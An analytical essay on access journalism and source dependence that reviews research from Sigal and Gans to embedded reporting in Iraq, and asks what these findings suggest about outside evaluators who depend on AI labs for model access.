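# Access Journalism and Source Dependence: What They Suggest About Outsiders Who Rely on AI Labs

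## What are access journalism and source dependence?

Access journalism is reporting in which reporters soften, delay or drop criticism of a source because they want to gain or keep access to it. "Access" means anything the reporter needs that the source can grant or withhold, such as an interview, a document, a seat on a military plane or an early look at a product. Source dependence, the underlying condition, is being unable to do one's work without what a particular source supplies. Social scientists have studied source dependence in American newsrooms since at least the early 1970s, mostly in coverage of government, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

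### Why news runs on regular sources

A newspaper or news programme has to fill a fixed space by a fixed hour. Editors cannot rely on unexpected events to fill it, so they assign reporters to places that produce news on a regular schedule. Such an assignment is called a beat, and it may cover a ministry, a courthouse, an industry or a single company. A beat reporter sees the same people every day and hears their gossip, while a general assignment reporter starts each story without that familiarity. Many of the people on a beat are official sources, who speak with the authority of an institution, such as a minister or a police spokesman.

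Reporters and sources follow conventions for sharing information. Under an embargo, the source supplies material early and the reporter promises not to publish before a set time. This gives reporters time to read a long document and lets the source choose the time of publication. In a background briefing, officials talk on condition that reporters do not name them. *Mediating the Message* (Shoemaker and Reese, 1996) sets out the Washington rules: reporters may attribute "background" material to something like "senior White House officials", may use "deep background" material without attributing it to anybody, and may not use off-the-record material at all. These rules let officials avoid answering for what they say. Reporters accept the terms because otherwise they would often get nothing.

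Journalists return to the same few people mostly because it is efficient, and they need not admire or fear them to do so. The sociologist Herbert Gans spent long periods in the 1960s and 1970s observing two television news programmes and two newsmagazines. In *Deciding What's News*, Gans (1979) concluded that journalists' overriding aim in choosing sources was efficiency, which meant getting the most usable news from the fewest people, quickly and at little expense. High officials suit that aim because one of them can speak for a whole agency and spare the reporter a dozen interviews. A reporter whose story comes under attack can also defend it by pointing to the official's rank. Once a source has provided usable news, reporters call that source again.

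### The classic accounts

The political scientist Leon Sigal measured reporters' reliance on officials in *Reporters and Officials* (1973). He recorded who the sources were, and how their information reached the reporter, for front-page stories in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, two papers that could presumably afford to gather news in other ways. American and foreign government officials made up about three quarters of all sources. Sigal divided the channels into routine ones (official proceedings, press releases, press conferences, speeches and ceremonies), informal ones (background briefings, leaks, other news organisations) and enterprise, where the reporter took the initiative.

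Shoemaker and Reese report that routine channels accounted for 58.2 percent of the total, informal channels for 15.7 percent and enterprise for 25.8 percent. The enterprise figure slightly overstates how much reporters found out on their own, since interviews made up 23.7 of those 25.8 points. That leaves about two percent for independent research, events witnessed first-hand and the reporter's own analysis. When Sigal looked only at stories filed from Washington, and counted only the channel that supplied the main part of each story, the routine share rose to 72 percent and the enterprise share fell to 8 percent.

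In *Invisible Power*, Brown, Bybee and colleagues (1987) set out to update Sigal's count, and Shoemaker and Reese report that the reliance on routine channels had persisted. Boland's *Introduction to US Politics* (1998) reproduces a table from the political scientist Doris Graber that covers several kinds of newspaper story. In it, government makes up 55 percent of front-page sources, and private individuals with no group behind them make up 4 percent. The government share is well below Sigal's three quarters, though the two counts may not have drawn their categories in the same way. A count of sources also cannot establish whether coverage was favorable, because a story that quotes only officials can still do serious damage to one of them.

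Gans compared the relationship between reporters and sources to a dance in which either partner can lead, but judged that "more often than not, sources do the leading." Reporters are short of time, so they seek out only a small number of people who have been useful before, and everyone else has to approach the reporters. Sources who need publicity to do their jobs, such as politicians, make themselves available constantly. Power also makes it easier to get coverage. A president can reach every news outlet at once, while people without power may have to riot before news crews come.

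But sources' influence over the news has limits. Editors still decide what runs, and Gans noticed that a source who refuses to talk can provoke the investigation they hoped to avoid. He described beat reporters and their sources as having obligations to each other, with the source holding somewhat more power because they can always give the next story to a competitor.

Oscar Gandy, a communication scholar, developed the economic side of this into a theory of "information subsidies" in *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982). A source that wants certain information to circulate pays to produce it, for example as a press release, ready-made statistics or a film clip. This lowers the reporter's cost of getting the information, so he uses more of it than he otherwise would. If Gandy is right, subsidies should work best on the poorest newsrooms, and some evidence supports this. Shoemaker and Reese cite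 a 1981 study by Martin and Singletary in which newspapers printed nearly 20 percent of press releases word for word, and non-daily papers did so more than the better-staffed dailies. At the rich national organisations Gans observed, secretaries often threw handouts away unopened, and the networks used other people's film only when they could not shoot their own. For example, they sometimes ran Pentagon film of the air war in Vietnam because they had no planes to film it from.

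Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky made the subsidy part of a larger and more political claim. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), they argued that news passes through five filters before it reaches the public, and that these favour the interests of government and large business. One filter is sourcing. Large bureaucracies supply a steady flow of material that passes as credible without much checking, whereas a critic's claim needs expensive verification. Journalists who rely on that flow become reluctant to offend the people who control it. To show the scale, Herman and Chomsky listed the publicity output of the US Air Force for 1979–80. Boland's copy of the list includes 140 newspapers with 690,000 copies a week, 615,000 news releases to hometown papers, 6,600 media interviews, 3,200 news conferences and 500 orientation flights for journalists. These figures show that the Air Force could put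 out far more material than any critic, but not how much of it editors printed or how it affected their judgment.

In 1990, W. Lance Bennett, another political scientist, proposed in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* that journalists "index" the range of views in news and editorials to the range of views among officials who can affect the outcome. Under this explanation, which requires neither a subsidy nor a threat, critics outside government get coverage when those officials disagree and disappear from it when the disagreement ends, whatever the public thinks.

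Bennett tested this on the *New York Times*'s coverage of American funding for the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Two coders read abstracts of 2,148 news items and opinion pieces from January 1983 to October 1986 and recorded every opinion on the policy, who held it, and whether it supported the policy. Of 889 opinions in news stories, 604 came from within the US government and 139 from Americans outside it. Polls, which showed public opposition averaging almost 60 percent, came up 30 times in nearly four years. Bennett then divided the period into 17 intervals around votes in Congress and compared the congressional opposition reported in the paper's news pages with the opposition on its opinion pages. The two tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.63 or 0.76 depending on the measure.

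In the spring and summer of 1986, the White House ran a campaign accusing wavering members of Congress of being soft on communism, and opposition in the House collapsed. Congressional opposition fell from 19 percent of all opinion in the newspaper to 5 percent. Opposition on the opinion pages fell to the bottom of its earlier range, although three regular columnists kept attacking the policy. Bennett argued that a responsible newspaper had more reason to object once opposition in the House had collapsed.

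Bennett's data cover one newspaper and one issue, as he acknowledged, and include only 17 data points. Both series come from that newspaper, so an editor's fading interest in Nicaragua could have lowered both. Bennett's best anecdote suggests otherwise. When he told Tom Brokaw, the NBC anchor, that the networks had dropped El Salvador as soon as Congress stopped arguing about it, Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do once Congress went silent.

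### Dependence, trade, habit and capture

These accounts describe different things, any of which can occur without the others. People cite them more or less interchangeably, as if they all described reporters becoming less critical of the people they need.

Reporters who depend on a source can still contradict it. Correspondents in Vietnam relied on the American military to reach the fighting, and Gans records that officers sometimes withheld transport when a battle was going badly. Yet long before the Tet offensive of 1968, many correspondents expressed doubts that the war could be won, while their editors in New York still gave more weight to Washington's optimism.

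A publication can trade coverage for access even when it hardly depends on the source. Suppose a magazine accepts a film star's conditions for a cover interview and leaves out an awkward subject. The magazine could have put someone else on the cover, and the writer may have no respect for the star. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) describes pressure to make such concessions as a constant in celebrity profiles, though it points out that less is at stake with celebrities than with people who control nuclear weapons. This is still access journalism in the full sense, because the magazine left out criticism in exchange for an interview.

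Indexing, the habit of following official debate, is also different, and the opinion pages in Bennett's study are a clear example. An editorial writer doesn't need an interview with a congressman to oppose a war. Yet the *Times*'s editorials went quiet when Congress did, without anyone having to offer the paper anything or threaten to take anything away. Timid coverage therefore isn't enough to show the effects of access, because indexing can produce it with no access at stake.

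Access-driven capture is a lasting tilt in someone's judgment towards the party that controls their access, caused by that control rather than by a salary or fee. The tilt can remain after the person no longer needs access. For example, a reporter who leaves an agency beat after ten years, wants nothing more from the agency and never made a bargain with it may still take its version of events as the starting point, even when other officials dispute it. Gans thought this happened "almost unconsciously" at the less visible agencies, because reporters spent a long time with one side and had little contact with its adversaries. Some reporters notice it in themselves. In CJR's *Who Sets the Narrative of Public Life* (2026), the sportswriter Jemele Hill recalls asking for a new beat after six years of covering Michigan State teams because she feared she was getting too chummy with them. In the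 same piece, the author Michael Wolff denies that a writer can get too close at all.

### Access reporting and accountability reporting

Dean Starkman, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, made a related distinction in *The Watchdog That Didn't Bark* (2014), his book on the business press before the 2008 financial crisis. Access reporting, in his terms, gets information from powerful people, such as a chief executive's plans or a coming merger, ideally a few hours before anyone else has it. Accountability reporting gathers information about powerful people, much of it from other sources, such as dissidents, junior employees, customers and court files. It is slower and more expensive, and its subjects seldom welcome it.

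Access reporting in this sense is a genre that a reporter can practise honestly. It becomes access journalism only when the reporter withholds criticism in exchange for the interview. Jay Rosen, who teaches journalism at New York University, similarly distinguishes in the trade magazine Editor & Publisher between "inside-out" reporting, which starts in the White House, and "outside-in" reporting, which might start with the agencies that receive its orders. Outside-in reporting takes longer, but its sources have less reason to spin.

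One article can also combine the two kinds of work. Erik Wemple, media critic of the *Washington Post*, reminded the magazine of Michael Hastings, whose long interview with General Stanley McChrystal was, in Wemple's view, one the Pentagon press corps would never have written. Hastings had plenty of access, but he needed continued access to the Pentagon less than its regular reporters did, and that seems to matter more than how much access he had.

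### An insult and a definition

"Access journalism" is often just an insult. Wemple told Editor & Publisher that it has become another way of "dissing journalists" after an interview someone thought too gentle. Joseph Lichterman of the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news, said that partisans often use the term in bad faith. He gave the example of Maggie Haberman of the *New York Times*, whom critics on the left accused of access journalism because they thought she wasn't tough enough on Donald Trump. Neither man thinks the charge is always baseless. In Rosen's account, which is the most useful, reporters weigh the value of a story now against the value of a source later, and the trouble starts when managing the source interferes with telling the truth.

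A useful definition of access journalism has to identify what the source could have withheld and what criticism the reporter softened, held back, or cut as a result. A friendly tone is not enough by itself. Showing that the possible loss of access caused the change requires some idea of what the same reporter, or a similar one with nothing to lose, would have published.

This standard is demanding, and some popular examples don't meet it. Wemple's model case is Fox News's coverage of the Trump administration, but hosts who already agreed with the president might well have praised him without getting a single interview. Lichterman mentions flattering coverage of a cookware brand whose founders were always available to reporters who needed content, which sounds closer to Gandy's subsidy than to a trade. Haberman's critics would need to point to a particular fact or judgment that she held back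 to keep a source, and Lichterman's account of them mentions none.

People have applied the idea to AI because a few frontier labs control much of what outsiders need in order to study them. These labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. An outside evaluator who wants to test a model before its release has to ask the company that built it, and will probably have to ask again for the next one. Beat reporters depend on their sources in a similar way, so evaluators may face the same temptations.

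## How can access change what someone says?

Access can change what outsiders publish even if none of them feels tempted to go easy on a source. A source can strike a bargain, punish a critic, do favours, supply the terms people use to discuss it, choose whom to admit, or write conditions into a contract. Several of these often happen at once, but each should produce different evidence in the published record, and a remedy for one may not address another.

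### Bargains

In an open bargain, the source offers an interview or a document on condition that the reporter leaves something out, delays it or treats it favourably. The economists Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales applied this idea to business news in 2003. *News Bias in Financial Journalists' Social Networks* (Xu, 2024) summarises their argument that financial journalists have an implicit reason to slant coverage in company managers' favour because they rely on those managers for information. The terms can go unstated, as when a manager returns calls only from friendly reporters.

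If reporters are bargaining for access, their favourable articles should cluster around exclusives, and the same reporters should be harder on companies that gave them nothing. Occasionally someone will also have put the terms in an email. Omissions are harder to find because a reader cannot count the articles that never ran. One solution is to start from a complete list of events that a newspaper could have covered. Durante, Fabiani and Peydró did this with banks' earnings announcements in *Media Capture by Banks*. Newspapers were more likely to cover their own lenders' announcements, relative to those of other banks, when the lenders reported profits than when they reported losses. Those newspapers depended on the banks for money, not access, but the method would work just as well with a list of an agency's known accidents.

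### Retaliation and the people who watch it

Retaliation probably matters more for its effect on everyone else than for its effect on the person targeted. *Avoiding Bad Press* (Westphal and Deephouse, 2010) proposed that chief executives respond to negative reports by limiting or cutting off contact with the journalist, and that this deters other journalists from writing negative reports later. Survey data on executives and journalists supported both claims.

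Fellow reporters can also punish journalists by taking away their access. *Media Capture and Information Monopolization in Japan* (Au and Kawai, 2010) describes the kisha clubs, associations of reporters who work from a room inside a ministry, a police headquarters or another institution. News organisations run these clubs themselves. In May 1946, the club at the prime minister's office expelled the newspaper Yomiuri-Hochi after its managing editor and one of its journalists joined a food protest outside the prime minister's residence. The American occupation authorities made the club readmit the newspaper, but the club kept its ban on the two men.

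Retaliation happens on a particular date, so researchers can check whether it followed a critical article. To detect self-censorship, they have to compare reporters. If reporters are censoring themselves, then after one reporter loses access, others who need the same source should become milder, while those who don't need it should carry on as before. A lack of retaliation is weak evidence that reporters write freely, because if they all expect punishment, none of them will publish anything that would provoke it.

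### An illustration: when is a critical story worth publishing?

A simple calculation shows how a small risk of retaliation can deter a valuable story. The numbers are invented. Suppose access is worth V to an outsider in each period, for example each year, and the outsider values a benefit next year at d times the same benefit now. Losing access from next year onwards then costs dV + d²V + d³V and so on, which adds up to dV/(1 − d). If a critical story brings a one-time gain of g and costs the outsider their access with probability p, they publish when

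g > p × dV/(1 − d).

With V = 10 and d = 0.9, all future access is worth 90. If p = 0.3, the story has to be worth more than 27, or almost three years of access, even though the source would probably have done nothing.

Now suppose a substitute source is worth 8 per year. An outsider who loses the original source is then worse off by only 2 per year, or 18 in total, and the threshold falls to 5.4. The outsider would now run a story worth 10, which they would have dropped without a substitute.

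A source's hold over an outsider therefore depends on how much more it provides than the outsider's next best option. A source worth 100 per year to an outsider who could get 98 elsewhere has no more hold than a source worth 2 that has no substitute. Monopoly sources have the strongest hold because the outsider has no alternative. An unreleased AI model is close to a monopoly source, since only the company that built it can let anyone use it.

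The threshold also depends on the other two quantities. Someone who expects to need the source only once has no future access to lose, so any worthwhile story clears the threshold. Michael Hastings was roughly in that position when he interviewed General McChrystal. And p is only the outsider's belief about the source. If a colleague's exclusion raises p from 0.3 to 0.6, the threshold doubles to 54, so one visible punishment can silence people the source has never contacted.

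The calculation simplifies by treating the loss of access as permanent and giving the outsider only two options, to publish or not. In practice, a writer can also publish the story but cut its most damaging paragraph, which lowers the risk of losing access and makes self-censorship much harder to detect.

### How many outsiders can a source keep quiet?

The calculation concerns one outsider, but *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) formally models how a government can silence a whole media industry. In the basic version, *n* outlets hold the same proof that the incumbent politician is bad, and the incumbent offers each a payment to suppress it. If all the others accept, an outlet that refuses gets the entire audience for the story, which is worth *a*. The incumbent therefore has to offer every outlet *a*, even though each would have earned only *a/n* if they had all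 published.

Silencing all n outlets costs the incumbent nτa, where τ is the cost of getting one unit of benefit to an outlet. Laws against bribery, for example, raise τ. If staying in office is worth r, the incumbent buys silence when n is at most r/(τa). With r = 100, a = 10 and τ = 2, the incumbent does so if there are five outlets or fewer. If there are six, the incumbent pays none of them and they all publish.

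Besley and Prat then replace the payments with access. The government loses nothing by granting interviews, but an interview is worth less to each outlet as more outlets get one. The government can keep bad news out of the press only if an interview shared by all the outlets is worth more to each of them than being the only one to break the bad news. An interview with a prime minister might be worth that much if three newspapers share it, but almost certainly not if fifty do.

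Besley and Prat offer some evidence that political leaders stay in office longer where a few newspapers dominate the market. In a sample of 88 countries, chief executives had been in office for an average of 10.8 years where the five largest newspapers had more than 75 percent of the market, and 5.3 years elsewhere. Besley and Prat call this evidence crude and do not claim that media concentration causes longer tenure. The evidence also doesn't show whether access played a role.

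The game in their model happens only once, so an outlet has no future access to lose. Au and Kawai made it a repeated game and allowed the government no favours except access. Interviews and press conferences are worth I in total each period, and the outlets divide this equally. A scandal comes along with probability q per period and is worth M. An outlet that breaks the silence collects M by itself. From then on, it loses its share of I and earns only its share of the income from ordinary scandal reporting, Mq/n. Without a press club, silence can last only if

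n ≤ d(I − Mq)/(M(1 − d)).

With a single outlet, this is the same calculation as in the illustration above, except that punishment is certain and ordinary scandal reporting is the substitute source. If d = 0.9, I = 10, M = 20 and q = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.6, so the government can keep three outlets quiet but not four.

A press club removes this protection. Au and Kawai assume that members can see when one of them is about to publish a scandal, and will stop it. The industry then decides as a single body, so adding members no longer helps. The outcome depends instead on how likely the ruling party is to stay in power, because a party out of office has no interviews to give. They use this to explain why the clubs lasted through the Liberal Democratic Party's unbroken rule from 1955 to 1993.

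They also assume that the opposition would abolish the clubs if it won. The opposition won in 2009 and tried to open some of them to all reporters. This proved difficult because, as WNYC's *Kisha Clubs* reported, the members wrote the rules. Even after the government changed, the members still had their own interest in keeping competitors out.

Both models assume that every outlet already knows the bad news, which is often false when the news comes from private access. Besley and Prat relax this assumption in another version, in which some outlets spend more on investigation than others. The incumbent then has to silence only the outlets that found something, and the outlets with the best investigators are the ones at risk of capture. If only two outsiders have seen a damaging document, the presence of a hundred others who haven't doesn't make those two harder to silence.

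### Favours and liking

People tend to return favours, even when nobody asks them to and they expect nothing more. Westphal and Deephouse proposed that executives ingratiate themselves with journalists after their companies report low earnings, and that the journalists respond with more positive reports, which their survey supported. Xu adds that frequent contact creates personal relationships, and that people with similar backgrounds may see a company's decisions in the same way even before any favours are done.

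Au and Kawai describe how the Japanese government tried to win reporters over. Hostile newspaper articles about the treaty that ended the Russo-Japanese War had led to a riot and brought down Prime Minister Katsura's first cabinet. When Katsura returned to office, officials gave the press clubs comfortable rooms and entertained their members lavishly several times a year. Newspapers gradually printed fewer articles that openly criticised the government. But officials also supplied the clubs with money and information, so it's impossible to tell how much of the change came from gratitude.

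In *The Scoop Machine*, Manabu Shintani of the weekly magazine Shukan Bunshun discusses a more recent case, in which a reporter played mahjong for about five hours with a Mr Kurokawa, widely seen as the government's choice for Japan's top prosecutor. Shintani thought that a good reporter should accept such an invitation, and he would have let his own staff go. He objected to the reporter publishing nothing afterwards.

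Unlike fear of retaliation, a writer's liking for a source is tied to a particular person. If liking is the cause, coverage should become less critical after an executive or official starts doing the writer favours and more critical when that person leaves, even if the successor offers the same access. Liking should also affect a writer who is about to retire and no longer needs the source.

### Absorbed framing

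Gans thought that beat reporters could take on an agency's outlook without noticing. This can happen even if they don't like anyone there, because they may keep describing a problem in the words they first heard used for it.

This should happen easily in the kisha clubs, where members attend the same briefings, receive the same handouts, discuss the news with each other and together outline the story they will all file. The writer de Lange, whom Au and Kawai quote, found that most articles in newspapers of the left, centre and right resembled each other in topic, tone and perspective. A bargain might explain why the papers all avoided a damaging subject, but it doesn't explain well why they covered harmless ones in the same way. But reporters who compare notes will write similar articles whatever the official line is, so official framing can't explain all of the uniformity.

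Japanese journalists disagree about how much the clubs matter. Kingston's *Watchdog Journalism in Japan Rebounds but Still Compromised* quotes a senior writer at the Asahi Shimbun who thinks critics exaggerate the clubs' role. In his view, officials use the clubs to make announcements and set the official agenda, but reporters find the most important information elsewhere. He also noted that the Japanese press has exposed major political scandals. Even so, control of the official agenda is a considerable power, and it is the one absorbed framing would predict.

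Framing is easier to study than most of these mechanisms because it leaves evidence in the text. Xu, for instance, compares the negative words in newspaper articles about takeovers with those in the companies' press releases. If access changes framing, a source's vocabulary should appear in an outsider's work soon after a briefing, spread to what they write about other organisations, and remain after the access ends. Shared mistakes would be especially good evidence, because better information cannot explain why people who attended a briefing repeat an error from it that people who were not there get right.

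### Who gets in

The group of outsiders with access to a source can become milder even if nobody in it changes their mind or withholds criticism. Suppose a source has worked once with 50 harsh outsiders and 50 mild ones. It invites back 20 percent of the harsh and 80 percent of the mild, which leaves 10 harsh and 40 mild. The harsh share falls from 50 percent to 20 percent. If the source applies the same rule again, 2 harsh and 32 mild remain, and the harsh share is below 6 percent.

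The first kisha club began when journalists asked for access to Japan's new parliament in 1890. The government agreed to admit only licensed national dailies and news agencies that had published continuously for at least two years. Au and Kawai point out that this excluded new papers whose politics the government did not yet know and papers it had recently banned or suspended. The government also issued only twenty gallery tickets per session and left the journalists to decide who would get them. They left out the regional and small papers, so outsiders did some of the selecting themselves.

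A selection effect can arise without anyone planning it. Staff may prefer to work with people who are pleasant to them, and harsh critics may stop applying. A source may also drop people whose work was careless, which could leave a group that is both milder and more accurate.

A researcher has to follow the same people over time to tell selection apart from a change of mind. Under pure selection, each person's work stays as critical as before, and only the group's average changes. Critics who lost access should still be critical elsewhere. Freedom House, which rates press freedom, reported in 2008 that journalists outside the club system did most of Japan's investigative reporting. That is equally consistent with selection and with self-censorship by club members, who had access to lose.

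### Contract terms

Some access comes with written conditions. Besides embargoes, these include confidentiality agreements, which forbid an outsider to disclose certain facts, and rights of review, which let the source read, and sometimes cut, a text before publication. These conditions limit what people can say, whatever they think. Many kisha clubs have an unusually broad version called the "blackboard agreement". Each club lists coming events on a blackboard, and members agree not to write stories based on the list, even to report that an official will discuss an issue in a few days.

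When a source has the right to review an outsider's work before publication, readers can be misled even if every published sentence is accurate. Suppose an outsider has ten findings, five favorable and five unfavorable, and the source removes three of the unfavorable ones as confidential. Readers see five favorable findings and two unfavorable ones, and may conclude that the outsider was impressed.

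Contracts should be the easiest way to show how access changes what someone says, at least for anyone who can read them, and this includes agreements between AI labs and outside evaluators. A researcher who can't see the contract can compare a draft with the published version, or check whether the person's statements change when the restrictions expire. If a mild insider turns critical the day after a confidentiality agreement ends, the agreement was probably holding them back, but if they stay mild, something else must explain it.

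### What if the insider is right?

An insider may also become milder because what they saw was reassuring. A critic who knows an organisation only from its press releases may suspect that it hides its failures, but then see its records and find that the staff investigate failures carefully and fix them. The critic's later work will be less harsh and also better. Readers who judge by tone alone can't distinguish this critic from one who has become less willing to criticise.

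Xu treats the two explanations as competing hypotheses about financial journalists. If connections to a company bring better information, connected journalists should write more informative articles, and the share price should become accurate sooner. If connections produce favouritism, the articles should be too positive, and the share price should rise on publication and later fall.

To separate them, Xu compares articles about the same takeover in the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*, which rules out the explanation that connected reporters cover better deals. He also uses cases in which a connected reporter changed jobs shortly before the announcement, since the timing of the move probably has nothing to do with the deal. In both comparisons, a connected reporter may still have reassuring private information about the deal that the other newspaper's reporter lacks. Later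 share prices help test for this, and in Xu's data the early gains disappeared, as favouritism predicts.

Most subjects have no share price, but later events can provide a similar test of insiders' judgement. If insiders were right to be reassured, we would expect them to make better predictions than comparable outsiders, with fewer false alarms and no more missed problems. Insiders who are protecting their access, or who have grown fond of the source, would probably miss too many problems at that organisation but do no worse than anyone else at predicting problems at its competitors.

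If access changes people's minds by giving them private information, it should make some of them more critical, because that information should sometimes be alarming. It is therefore suspicious if everyone given access becomes milder. This isn't conclusive, because organisations with something to hide may refuse access altogether, in which case the ones outsiders get to see really would be better than average.

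Another useful check is to compare what someone says in private with what they publish. Someone who is censoring themselves will be harsher in private, while a person who has honestly changed their mind will say the same thing to a friend as in print and can usually name the evidence that persuaded them, unless a contract forbids it. This check won't detect the effects of liking a source or absorbing its framing, because those change what a person believes. To detect them, a researcher would need to show the same evidence to people who have never dealt with the source and see whether they find it as reassuring.

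The explanations can also be true of the same person. An insider may be right that an organisation is safer than its critics think, and still leave out the worst thing they saw there because they want to be invited back.

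## Does access soften coverage of governments and armies?

When American and allied forces invaded Iraq in March 2003, hundreds of reporters travelled with military units while others covered the war from outside them. Researchers could therefore compare coverage of the same war in the same weeks by journalists with very different access. Such a comparison is rarely possible with a ministry or the White House, so the invasion is the best-measured case of how access to a government affects coverage.

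### Living with a unit

The Pentagon called the reporters who travelled with its units "embedded". Counts range from nearly 600 in *Controlling the Media in Iraq*, an article by the sociologist Andrew Lindner in the magazine Contexts, to 775 in *Lens crafters*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Embedded reporters ate, slept and moved with one unit and could not switch to another. The unit gave them transport, food and protection, so they depended on their sources for their safety as well as their stories. Reporters who worked without a unit became known as unilaterals.

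Before joining a unit, reporters signed an agreement to follow ground rules. Lindner writes that these rules let the government dismiss a reporter at any time for any reason, required a military escort, and let officials review reports before release. In *Degrees of Access*, a master's thesis on the programme, Walton (2008) instead describes reporters informally censoring themselves based on the rules, without formally submitting copy to censors. The Pentagon's February 2003 guidance supports Walton on this point. It provided for no general review of reports, only a security check when a reporter had agreed to one in return for a commander sharing sensitive information.

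Bryan Whitman, a Pentagon spokesman, explained the programme by saying that independent observers could counter Saddam Hussein's lies and that Americans deserved to see how professional their forces were. According to Walton, its designers also hoped that reporters would befriend the soldiers and that coverage would be positive overall.

### Tone

Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, in *Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units* (2004), tested whether newspaper coverage bore out that hope. They collected 291 articles from the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Chicago Tribune*, covering the first five days of operations in Iraq in 2003, Afghanistan in 2001 and the Gulf War's ground campaign in 1991. Coders rated each article's tone towards the military on six seven-point scales, such as foolish to wise and negative to positive, with 4 as the midpoint. Embedded reporters'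 articles were slightly favourable, averaging 4.27, and non-embedded reporters' articles were slightly unfavourable, averaging 3.42. Embedded reporters' articles also made individual soldiers seem more trustworthy, scoring 4.66 on a five-point scale compared with 3.92 for non-embedded reporters' articles.

The published counts suggest that this comparison mixes articles from different wars. The embedded, non-embedded and unidentified groups add up to 271 articles with a tone score, the same total as for all three wars, so the non-embedded group seems to include articles from 1991 and 2001. The embedded group may include some too. If all 94 of its articles came from the 2003 invasion, the other 26 articles about that invasion would have to average about 1.6 to give the war's overall score of 3.70, which is hardly believable. The averages for the three wars lie within 0.4 points of each other,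 so mixing them probably can't explain the whole gap, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of embedding in Iraq as cleanly as the paper suggests.

A follow-up study found a smaller difference. *A Comparison of Embedded and Nonembedded Print Coverage of the U.S. Invasion* (Haigh, Pfau and colleagues, 2006) sampled 452 articles from the same newspapers. Half of the sampled days fell during the invasion and half in November 2004, around the battle of Fallujah. Embedded reporters' articles averaged 4.48 for tone and the others 4.13. Embedding accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in tone, and the gap did not differ significantly between the two periods. The coders could identify only 50 of the articles as coming from embedded reporters, compared with 375 from others.

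The coders in both studies were military public affairs staff taking a university course. Pfau and colleagues acknowledged that this might bias the scores but argued that the bias would affect both groups of articles. That defence holds only if the bias affects both groups equally, and a public affairs officer might respond more favourably to a story told from inside a unit. The coders also worked out from each article whether its reporter was embedded, so they weren't blind to the variable being tested.

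On television, the difference was smaller still. *Embedding the Truth* (2005), by Sean Aday, Steven Livingston and Maeve Hebert, analyzed 1,820 stories on five American networks and Al Jazeera. Lindner reports its figures for a supportive tone as 9 percent for embedded reporters and 5.6 percent for unilaterals. Walton quotes its finding that embedded reporters had among the highest shares of neutral stories of any type of reporter. The GW Hatchet's *SMPA profs analyze war coverage* (2004) reported that Aday and Livingston had found fewer differences between types of reporter than they expected. In those early results, Fox News was supportive in about 40 percent of its stories, while most American channels were neutral. The channel was a better predictor of a story's tone than whether the reporter was embedded.

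An army that keeps reporters away from the fighting may also get coverage just as favourable as one that invites them in. Pfau and colleagues expected the 2003 invasion to get more positive coverage than the earlier wars because it had so many embedded reporters, but it didn't. Its coverage averaged 3.70, between 3.50 for Afghanistan and 3.90 for the 1991 Gulf War, when the military confined most reporters to escorted pools that shared their material. The comparison covers only five days of each war, though, and the 1991 ground campaign was a quick victory, which would have made any army look good.

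### Subjects and sources

An article can be neutral in tone and still leave out most of what happened. Lindner therefore recorded what reporters covered and whom they quoted. He and two assistants coded 742 print articles from the first six weeks of the war, with up to five articles from each of 156 journalists in Iraq. He divided the journalists into those embedded with military units, those who stayed in Baghdad, and independents who travelled freely. Penn State's *Embedded reporting influences war coverage, study shows* gives many of the percentages, and Contexts gives others.

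| Share of articles that | Embedded | Independent | Based in Baghdad |
|---|---|---|---|
| used a soldier as a source | 93% | 43% | 24% |
| covered combat | 46% | 46% | 35% |
| told a soldier's human-interest story | 37% | 1% | 0% |
| reported civilian deaths | 12% | 30% | 50% |

These gaps are much larger than the differences in tone. At least 2,100 Iraqi civilians died in those six weeks, and about one in eight articles by embedded reporters mentioned any civilian deaths. Almost three quarters of articles by independent reporters and 75 percent of those from Baghdad used an Iraqi source. Embedded reporters quoted Iraqis far less often. In Aday and Livingston's early television results, reporters who were not embedded were also more likely to report civilian casualties.

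Embedded reporters covered combat as often as independent reporters did, but they mostly described the war's danger to the soldiers around them. Lindner calls the claim that they wrote only "fluff pieces" about homesick soldiers patently false.

Studies that look only at a reporter's language can miss whose voices a report leaves out. PR Watch's *Embedded Reporters' Pronouns Aren't the Problem* describes an Indiana University study that counted personal pronouns in CNN reports. Embedded reporters used more of them, but the researchers judged the reports free of personal values and ideology. A report could meet that standard even if no Iraqi spoke in it.

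How much this mattered to a reader depended on the newspaper. Embedded reporters wrote all of *USA Today*'s articles in Lindner's sample, but only 37 percent of the *New York Times*'s, while independent reporters wrote 52 percent. Across the sample, embedded reporters wrote 71 percent of the 186 front-page articles, so many readers did get their war news mainly from them, although Katherine Skiba of the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* told the Reporters Committee that nobody had ever proposed telling the story of the war through embedded reporters alone.

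### Why did embedded reporters write differently?

Lindner thinks this was mainly because the reporters couldn't go anywhere else. George Wilson, who travelled with a unit for *National Journal*, compared himself to the second dog on a dogsled team, who sees a lot of the dog in front and a little of what passes on either side. A reporter in an armoured column can describe an exchange of fire but can't stop to find out who died in the houses along the road. This restriction explains the differences in subject and source well, without assuming that reporters sympathised with the soldiers or feared losing access.

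Comparing embedded reporters with those in Baghdad can't separate the effect of viewpoint from that of dependence. The Baghdad reporters' view was just as narrow, from the other side. They wrote no human-interest stories about soldiers and reported civilian deaths more than anyone, which seems to support viewpoint as the explanation. But for the first weeks, many of them also attended Iraqi government briefings and toured the city with official minders, and that government wanted civilian deaths covered. Both groups reported most on what they could see, which was also what their hosts preferred them to see. Comparing embedded reporters with independents has the same problem, because the independents relied less on either army but also had a different viewpoint.

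Viewpoint could also explain some of the difference in tone. If nearly every article quotes soldiers, the coverage will sound hopeful when the soldiers are hopeful. A researcher could check this by comparing articles about the same event that quote the same kinds of people, but none of these studies did.

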